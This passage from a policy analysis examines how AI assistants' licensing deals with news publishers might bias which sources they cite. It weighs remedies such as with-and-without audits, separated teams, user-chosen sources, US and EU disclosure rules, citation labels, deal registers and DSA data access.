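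A regulator could test compliance by ordering the company to run the same questions through its assistant with and without information about deals. If partners receive 40% of citations with that information and 38% without it, and repeated runs normally differ by less than half a percentage point, deal status is affecting the choice of sources. The test would still miss the advantage partners get from better feeds unless the company also replaced those feeds with ordinary crawled pages.

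### Separate teams

A company could also separate the staff who negotiate deals from those who build the ranking. The ranking team would not know which publishers were partners or what each use of their content cost, and a billing team would work out the payments afterwards.

Investment banks offer some evidence on how well separating advice from sales works. After a settlement in 2003, large American banks had to keep the analysts who rated companies' shares apart from the bankers who sold services to those companies. In *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (2009), Kadan, Madureira and colleagues found that analysts whose banks had business ties to a company were no longer more likely than others to rate its shares optimistically, but were still reluctant to give pessimistic ratings. Recommendations also became less informative overall.

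Keeping these teams separate conflicts with some of the contracts AI companies seem to have signed. If OpenAI has promised a newspaper that ChatGPT "will display" its work, someone has to make sure that it does. OpenAI could keep the teams apart only if its contracts covered permission and payment without guaranteeing any particular amount of display. Separation would also not reduce accidental favouritism.

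Outsiders can't easily check that the teams are separate. Separating them would be most useful alongside tests of the answers, because it removes a motive for favouritism but doesn't show whether the favouritism has stopped.

### Sources chosen by users

Users could also choose which publishers their assistant favours. Google Search already lets people pick preferred news sources. Assistants seem able to follow such choices, since the models in Hagar's experiment did so after reading one sentence about a publisher.

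Letting users select sources would help most where they know more than the company does. A Harwick resident probably knows that the Gazette covers the town better than any national newspaper. If they selected it, the assistant could check it first for local questions, whether or not the Gazette had a deal with the company.

But many people never change their settings, and those who do will mostly pick publishers they already know. Publishers also compete to be picked. Januschewsky's article criticising Google carries a button that asks readers to make the site a preferred Google source. National newspapers can show such a button to millions of readers, so the feature may strengthen the publishers that already have deals.

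People may also choose unreliable sources. One of Hagar's models cited an unreliable article more often for a user who distrusted mainstream media. An assistant could reduce this risk by applying the user's preference only between sources of similar quality, and by still showing a warning or correction from other sources.

If an AI company shows users a list of suggested sources, it must not sell places on that list. Google made this mistake on Android phones in Europe, where in 2020 it began auctioning places on the screen that asked people to choose a search engine. DuckDuckGo, a small competitor, lost its place in most countries because it would not bid enough. Google stopped charging search engines for places in 2021. A search box where users can type the name of any publisher would avoid the problem.

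Users' publisher preferences could also help reveal favouritism. Researchers could set some accounts to prefer a publisher with a deal and others to prefer an equally well-known publisher without one, then ask the assistant the same questions from every account. If the assistant followed the preference for the partner much more often, even when both publishers had suitable articles it could read, the deal would be a plausible reason.

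## Disclosure: existing rules, evidence on labels, and options for AI answers

An AI company could also keep its ranking unchanged and tell users about its deals. Broadcasters and search engines have had to disclose hidden payments for decades. But most of these rules were written for payments from whoever wants the promotion. In a content deal, the AI company pays its partner, so it could favour that partner for commercial reasons without breaking many of these rules.

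### American rules on hidden payment

Payola is secretly paying a radio station to play a record. American law bans the secrecy rather than the payment. According to the FCC, the US broadcasting regulator, a station must tell its audience when it airs something in exchange for money, services or anything else of value. If a record company secretly pays a presenter instead of the station, both risk a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

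The law is still in force, but it covers only broadcasters, so it doesn't apply to ChatGPT or Spotify. It also doesn't treat an ordinary licence fee as payola, because the station is the one paying. A closer case is material that a station gets free or for a nominal charge. Under the statute, reproduced in LegalFix's *§ 317. Announcement of payment for broadcast*, the station need not announce such material unless the supplier provided it in return for a mention that goes beyond what its use reasonably calls for.

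By that standard, a newspaper buys promotion if it cuts its price in return for the "richer brand expression" mentioned in OpenAI's leaked pitch deck, but not if it lets an assistant use its articles cheaply in return for a normal credit. In February 2025, the FCC warned stations about a similar deal, in which musicians play at a station's concert for little or no money in exchange for more airtime.

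The FTC regulates search engines under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive practices. In 2002, its staff answered a complaint from the consumer group Commercial Alert about search engines that sold places in their results. The staff agreed that search engines should clearly disclose when a website has paid for a higher position. Otherwise, people might believe the site ranked higher because it was more relevant.

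FTC staff wrote again in 2013 to seven general search engines and 17 specialised ones because they had "observed a decline in compliance" (Weiss, 2013). The FTC said the principle would hold whatever form search took in future, and mentioned voice assistants, so the chat format is no obstacle to applying it. The direction of payment may be an obstacle, because the covering letter from Engle (2013), an official in the FTC's advertising division, asked companies to make clear if their results depended even partly on "payment by a third party".

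A publisher that accepts a lower fee in return for prominence might fall within that wording. Suppose an AI company would pay a newspaper $10 million a year for its articles alone, but the newspaper accepts $8 million because the assistant will also feature it. The newspaper has in effect paid $2 million a year for promotion. But the contract shows only the $8 million payment, so an investigator would have to work out what price the two sides would have agreed on without the promotion.

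The FTC's letters are staff guidance and are not legally binding, though Section 5 is. *The Luring Test*, a 2023 blog post about chatbots by the FTC lawyer Atleson, is the guidance that fits content deals best, but it isn't binding either. The Fashion Law quotes its advice that people should know if an AI product is steering them towards a website or product "because of a commercial relationship". This covers a deal whichever side pays, and WilmerHale's *FTC Warns Companies about Generative AI* (2023) listed it among the main lessons for businesses. The FTC has since distanced itself from much of what it wrote about technology in those years. In March 2025 it deleted more than 300 posts from its website, according to Gizmodo.

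In July 2026 the FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement about AI companies that secretly distort their systems' answers. The statement is mainly about ideology, but some of its reasoning applies more broadly. According to a passage quoted by the law firm Reed Smith, steering answers towards "unexpected objectives" is likely to deceive users unless the company tells them. Someone who asks an assistant for the news probably doesn't expect the answer to help its maker meet a commitment to a newspaper.

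Another law firm, Frankfurt Kurnit (2026), explains that the statement concerns deliberate design decisions, not errors caused by technical limits. It might therefore cover a ranking bonus for partners, but probably not an assistant that missed the Harwick Gazette because the Courier's feed was tidier. The FTC took comments until 31 July and does not appear to have adopted a final version. Even a final version would only explain how the agency intends to apply Section 5.

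### European rules on ranking

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has banned undisclosed payment for a higher ranking in search results since May 2022. The ban also covers indirect payment, such as a trader accepting extra obligations to the search provider that specifically lead to a higher position. This wording seems to cover the newspaper's $2 million discount more easily than the FTC's letters do. But the ban applies to the ranking of "products", and it is unclear whether a link to a free news article counts as one.

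A second European law, the 2019 regulation on relations between platforms and businesses, requires search engines to publish the main parameters that determine their rankings and the relative importance of each. If an AI company's contracts were among those parameters, it would have to list them, whichever side paid. But a small ranking bonus for partners might not qualify as a main parameter, even if it decided one in ten close contests. The regulation may also be repealed, as the European Commission proposed in November 2025.

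The Digital Services Act (DSA) has a similar rule about recommender systems, the software that suggests content to users. The rule applies to online platforms, such as social networks, which the DSA treats as a separate category from search engines. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that ChatGPT is a hybrid of a search engine and a platform, partly because users can build custom versions of it. Even if they are right, the rule might cover only ChatGPT's platform features and not the choice of sources in an answer.

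The DSA's strictest duties apply to search engines and platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search function averaged about 159 million such users in the six months to March 2026, according to *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026). On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first chatbot it has designated. Companies that breach the rules can be fined up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

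Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, and the law firm Slaughter and May (2026) say the new duties start in January 2027. Hajdari says they start at the end of November, but also that OpenAI has four months, which would run to the end of December. The DSA's more general duties for search engines already applied to ChatGPT.

The DSA will require OpenAI to assess and reduce the risks ChatGPT poses to society, including risks to media pluralism. Vermeulen and Lemoine conclude that the assessment should cover how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects publishers' visibility. Of the rules in force, this one fits content deals best because it concerns effects on the media rather than who paid whom. But OpenAI writes the assessment, and could discuss publishers at length without examining its own contracts.

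The designation also does not clearly cover answers that ChatGPT gives without searching. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that ChatGPT uses search for 46% of queries. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the rest of the chatbot might count as a "related system" that OpenAI has to assess, but the Commission has not decided whether it does.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Does it reach content deals? |
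|---|---|---|
| US payola law | In force for broadcasters | No |
| FTC letters to search engines | Staff guidance | Perhaps, if the publisher gave a discount for prominence |
| FTC post on chatbots | Never binding | Yes, if the deal steers users |
| FTC policy statement | Proposed | Perhaps, if the favouritism is deliberate |
| EU ban on undisclosed paid ranking | In force | Perhaps, if the publisher gave something up for its position |
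| EU duty to publish ranking parameters | Commission has proposed repeal | Only if deals are a main parameter |
| DSA risk assessment | Applies to ChatGPT search from January 2027 | Yes, through media pluralism |

### What OpenAI discloses now

OpenAI describes how ChatGPT chooses search results in *Transparency & content moderation*, a page last updated on 4 May 2026. Language models assess the meaning, intent and relevance of content, and automated systems decide which results to show, "considering factors like user intent, relevance, and recency". The page does not mention content deals. It also does not rank the factors by importance, which the European regulation requires search engines to do.

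The omission doesn't show whether deals affect the ranking. A company whose deals had no effect might see no reason to mention them, but the list gives only examples, so it could also leave out a real influence. OpenAI does acknowledge that when it uses another company's search results, that company's ranking affects the order of sources in ChatGPT's sidebar, and that product results rely partly on prices and descriptions from third parties.

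OpenAI's advice to website owners is similar. Its help page says that nobody is guaranteed a place, and its *Publishers and Developers* says that any public website can appear in ChatGPT search. Neither mentions deals. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT search in 2024, it said that ChatGPT used "content provided directly by" its partners (quoted by Lorente and Gardhouse). A user who found that announcement would know that partners supply material, but not whether that material has an advantage.

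OpenAI makes much firmer promises about advertisements:

| | Advertisements | Content deals |
|---|---|---|
| What the user sees | A label, apart from the answer | A credit and a link, inside the answer |
| Does the money affect the answer? | OpenAI says no | OpenAI said in 2024 that partners would get no automatic priority |
| Public record | A searchable archive of ads in the EU from 2027 | Announcements, when the parties choose to make them |

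The DSA also requires the ad archive. If the Courier bought an advertisement in ChatGPT, anyone could look up who had paid for it and when it ran. If the Courier instead accepted a lower licence fee in return for a prominent link, the archive would probably have no record of the deal.

### How people respond to labels

Many people overlook labels on search advertisements or don't understand them. Didit (2013), a marketing agency, reports that 62% of searchers did not know that search engines showed both paid and unpaid results, and only 18% said they could always tell them apart. Didit attributes these figures to a 2012 study, but the Pew Research Center published the same figures in 2005, so they are probably too old to describe people today.

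Testing whether people can recognize advertisements is more informative than asking them if they can. In *Users' Understanding of Search Engine Advertisements* (2017), Lewandowski showed screenshots of Google results to 1,000 people chosen to represent German internet users. Only 1.3% marked every advertisement and ordinary result correctly. One mistake on any screenshot counted as failure, but even on individual screenshots, no more than 35% marked everything correctly. People who could not distinguish advertisements from ordinary results chose advertisements about twice as often as those who could.

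The wording of a label also affects how users respond. In *Advertising Disclosures*, Edelman and Gilchrist (2012) randomly changed the labels on search advertisements for some users. Those who saw "Paid Advertisement" clicked on about a quarter fewer advertisements than those who saw "Sponsored Link" or "Ad". All three labels were accurate, so a company can comply with a labelling rule and still choose the words that change behaviour least.

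Labels seem to be less effective in a conversation with a chatbot. For *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that put personalised advertisements in its answers and tested it on 179 people. Participants had trouble spotting the advertisements and preferred answers that contained hidden ones. They tended not to click on the notice that explained the advertising, and some instead asked the chatbot to change their advertising settings.

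In Salvi and colleagues' experiment with e-books, labeling the sponsored books did not significantly reduce the persuasive chatbot's influence. A label discloses that someone has an interest in the choice, but it doesn't supply the missing praise for the other books. Similarly, in news, a label on the Courier's link would not change a dismissive summary of the Gazette's report.

Labels can also make people distrust accurate information. Toff and Simon, in *“Or They Could Just Not Use It?”*, found that American readers trusted news less when it was labeled as AI-generated, although they did not judge the articles to be less accurate. Listing the sources behind an article largely removed the effect. A label about a content deal might reduce trust in the same way. In the version of the Harwick story where the Courier's licensed article warned households with infants, parents might ignore the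 warning if they took the label as a sign of advertising.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosure can also change what the adviser does. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar. The estimators saw each jar briefly from a distance, while advisers could examine it closely before suggesting a figure. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate. Others earned more when it was high, and in half of those cases the researchers told the estimator about the incentive.

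Advisers who earned money for accuracy suggested about $16 per jar on average. Those who earned money for high estimates suggested about $20 when their incentive was secret and $24 when the estimator knew about it. The estimators discounted the advice more after the disclosure, but not enough to offset the extra $4, and their estimates rose from about $17 to $18. With disclosure, the estimators earned less and the advisers earned more.

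Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons. An adviser who expects people to discount a figure can exaggerate it to compensate. Advisers may also feel freer to give biased advice once the other person has been warned.

The second reason could apply to the people who run an AI company. In Inderst and Ottaviani's model, a bad conscience is part of what deters an adviser from giving bad advice. The adviser in the earlier example stood to lose 10 cents by giving bad advice, and recommended A if it had at least a 30% chance of being the better match. If disclosure made the adviser feel less responsible and halved that loss, the threshold would fall to 10%. A lawyer who could point to a notice under every answer might similarly worry less about a contract that promised prominence.

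This is only an analogy. Cain and colleagues studied people playing a short game in which advisers did not risk losing customers and could not give up the incentive. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest. More advisers avoided the conflict when they would have had to disclose it, so that they would have nothing to declare. An AI company has this choice when it negotiates a contract, because it can pay for articles without promising to display them. Disclosure should therefore do more good if it covers promises to display articles and not only the existence of a deal.

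### Five ways to disclose a deal

| Option | What it reveals | Who could use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label on each partner citation | That the company pays this publisher | Users who look at the sources | Shows nothing about sources left out |
| Notice on the answer | How much the answer relies on partners | Anyone who reads the answer | People stop noticing it |
| Public register of deals | Who has a deal, and with what promises | Researchers, publishers and regulators | Vague descriptions of the terms |
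| Statement about ranking | Whether the company uses deals to choose sources | Regulators and courts | Outsiders can't check it |
| Data access for auditors | Whether deals change the answers | Auditors and some researchers | Slow, and much of it confidential |

### A label on each partner citation

A label on a citation discloses the deal when users see the source, but it doesn't show whether the deal changed anything. Suppose ChatGPT would cite a newspaper 100 times without a deal, and the deal adds 15 citations, in line with the lower estimate from the OtterlyAI and PressRanger data. All 115 citations would carry the label, but the deal would have caused only 13% of them. With the higher estimate of 46%, it would have caused just under a third.

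Users also wouldn't see the label in the cases where a deal does the most harm. It can't appear on the Gazette's boil-water notice if the assistant never cites the Gazette. If a usage fee leads an assistant to avoid a partner, the answer has no label. When two sources share one citation in ChatGPT, the label on the second would stay hidden until the user opened the citation.

The software should attach the label automatically from a list of contracts, because language models' answers often omit commercial ties, as they did in Wu and colleagues' test involving flights.

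The words need care as well. "Partner" sounds like a mark of approval, and publishers would probably be glad to have it beside their names. "Paid source" suggests that the newspaper paid to appear. A better label would name the payer:

> ExampleAI pays the Courier to use its articles. This is not a rating of their accuracy.

Even this wording could mislead readers. Some will assume that a company pays only for the best journalism, despite the second sentence. Others may conclude that ExampleAI used the Gazette's work without permission, or that it cited the Courier because of the contract. Adding "The payment did not affect our choice of source" would address the last concern, but ExampleAI should add it only if it has tested the claim.

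ExampleAI could test how people read the label before using it. It could show three groups the same answer about Harwick's water, one with no label, one with the word "Partner" and one with the two sentences above. It would then ask readers who paid whom, which newspaper was more likely to be right and whether they would check another source. If 30% of the group without a label trusted the Courier more than the Gazette, and 40% of a group with a label did, readers would be treating that label as an endorsement. The test would need about 360 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of that size.

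The researchers should repeat the test with a wrong answer. A label would be useful if it made people check the wrong answer more often but not the right one. If it lowered trust in both equally, it would only make the assistant less helpful.

### A notice on the answer

A notice can cover uncited partner material that influenced the answer, such as the Reddit threads that ChatGPT fetched but did not cite. It could disclose, for example, that the assistant read 12 articles, 7 of them from publishers that the AI company pays.

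A general notice, such as "Some of our sources have agreements with us", would be easier to write but nearly useless, because it would be true of almost any answer that used search and people would soon stop reading it. If a deal did change the answers, the notice would also fall short of what the FTC proposed in July. Frankfurt Kurnit reports that the proposal would require disclosures to be more prominent the further a company departs from what users expect.

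A notice would help the Harwick resident most if it included what the answer left out, such as "The Harwick Gazette published a later report that this answer does not use." OpenAI already has some of the technology for this. It tells publishers that its Atlas browser may show the title and link of a relevant page even when the site blocks its crawler. A title such as "Streets east of the river must keep boiling water" could be enough to protect the resident. But the assistant can list only the pages its search has found, and a long list of unused sources would be as easy to ignore as the one ChatGPT already keeps under "More".

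### IPPR's "nutrition labels"

IPPR, the think tank that measured The Guardian's prominence in ChatGPT, has proposed standardised "nutrition labels" for AI news to show where answers come from and how they are shaped. It also wants users to have more active choice about the answers they get, according to Tobitt. Such a label would combine the disclosure notice with an explanation of how the assistant selects sources, and a common format would let people compare ChatGPT with Gemini.

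The comparison with food is imperfect because a laboratory can measure the sugar in a biscuit, but there is no agreed way to measure how much a contract influenced an answer. An AI company could report the share of citations that went to partners, but that number would be hard to interpret. An assistant with no deals would score zero even if its sources were poor, while one that had deals with every good newspaper in the country would score close to 100%.

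Experience with news labels suggests that few people would change their habits. *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality and fail to reduce misperceptions* (Aslett, Guess and colleagues, 2022) tested NewsGuard, a browser extension that puts credibility ratings beside links to news sites. After three weeks, there was no detectable change in how much low-quality news people read on average, though the heaviest readers of such news may have improved their news diets.

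Food labels have had a large effect on manufacturers, however. Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues combined the results of 60 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors and Industry Practices* (2019) and found that labelling was associated with a 64% fall in artificial trans fat in products. An AI company might likewise reduce its reliance on a few partners if journalists and competitors could quote the share of partners shown on its label, even if most users never looked at it. But it might do so by citing worse sources, so the label would also need some measure of quality.

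### A public register of deals

A register would mainly serve researchers, publishers and regulators. For each deal, the AI company could publish:

- the publisher's websites that the deal covers
- the dates when the contract, the feed and any change in crawler access began, and when they ended
- whether payment is fixed or depends on use
- any promise about how often or how prominently the assistant will display the work
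- anything else the publisher gives in return, such as buying the company's software

These facts would make the missing before-and-after study much easier. Researchers would know that GEDI's feed had not started when its deal was announced, and could separate partners paid a fixed fee from those paid by usage. They would not have to decide for themselves whether Google's payments to Mediahuis covered AI.

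The register doesn't need to include prices. Publishing them might help small newspapers negotiate, but it could also help AI companies keep their offers similar. The AI company's promises about how it will display content matter more for users, and the company could reveal them without saying what it paid.

A company could still describe those promises so vaguely that outsiders learned little from the register. An entry as vague as the public promise that ChatGPT "will highlight" The Washington Post's journalism would add nothing. A regulator could require the exact wording of any clause about display, but the two sides might then agree on display orally instead of in the contract, which would be harder for the publisher to enforce.

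The requirement would at least give companies a reason to avoid such clauses, just as advisers in Sah and Loewenstein's experiment avoided conflicts of interest they would have had to disclose. An entry that read "No promise of display" would be good publicity, and a company that had not planned to favour anyone would give up nothing to publish one.

### A statement about whether deals affect ranking

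OpenAI could publish a statement about content deals as firm as the one it makes about advertisements. Its 2024 assurance, which ruled out only automatic priority for partners, is too weak. A better version might read:

> We do not consider whether we have a contract with a publisher, or what its articles cost us, when we search for, select, order, describe or display sources.

This statement covers the steps at which a deal could enter an answer, as well as the temptation to avoid an expensive partner. It would also matter legally in the United States, because a company that made it while giving partners a bonus would be deceiving its users in the ordinary sense of Section 5 of the FTC Act. The FTC would not have to decide whether a discount counts as payment.

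Some companies could not honestly sign it. Apple, for example, has promised to include its partners' reporting in Siri AI's answers. Such a company could instead describe the exception, such as showing Associated Press results first for questions about election counts, and users might well approve of it.

If several companies published the full statement, another company's failure to publish one would also be informative. But a company could keep to its statement and still give only its partners a live feed, so the statement should also cover whether publishers without a deal can supply articles in the same way. Outsiders would still need the company's data to check the statement.

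### Access for auditors and researchers

The DSA will soon give outsiders access to some of that data. OpenAI must have an independent audit at least once a year, and vetted researchers can request internal data to study risks to society. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews harm media pluralism by reducing clicks to news sites. Unvetted researchers can request data that is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface, but that probably would not include the kind of hidden source labels that disappeared in July 2026.

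A vetted researcher could ask for a random sample of news questions, with every page ChatGPT retrieved for each one, the pages' ranking, which pages it cited and which publishers had a contract. The researcher could then check whether ChatGPT ranked partners' articles higher or cited them more often than other publishers' articles that matched the question equally well. The data alone would not show what ChatGPT would have answered without the deals.

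For that, an auditor would need the company to run the same questions with and without its information about deals. The auditor would need about 9,300 citations from each version to have a good chance of detecting a difference as small as 40% versus 38% in partners' share of citations. Citations in the same answer tend to resemble one another, so the real number would be higher. An AI company could produce that many in minutes, but an outside researcher would have to collect them through the app.

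The DSA does not require this experiment. Auditors check whether a company has met its duties under the law, so they might examine content deals only if the risk assessment had identified them as a risk. OpenAI can also object to a researcher's request if it would expose trade secrets, as a request for the contracts likely would. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, would then have to decide whether less information would be enough for the research, such as a list of partners without the prices.

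The auditors have their own conflict of interest, because the company they audit pays them. The audits will also take time. The Commission designated the first services under the DSA in April 2023, and those services published their audits 19 months later, in November 2024. On the same timetable, the first audit of ChatGPT would appear around the end of March 2028. OpenAI could publish the results of a with-and-without test much sooner and let an auditor repeat it.
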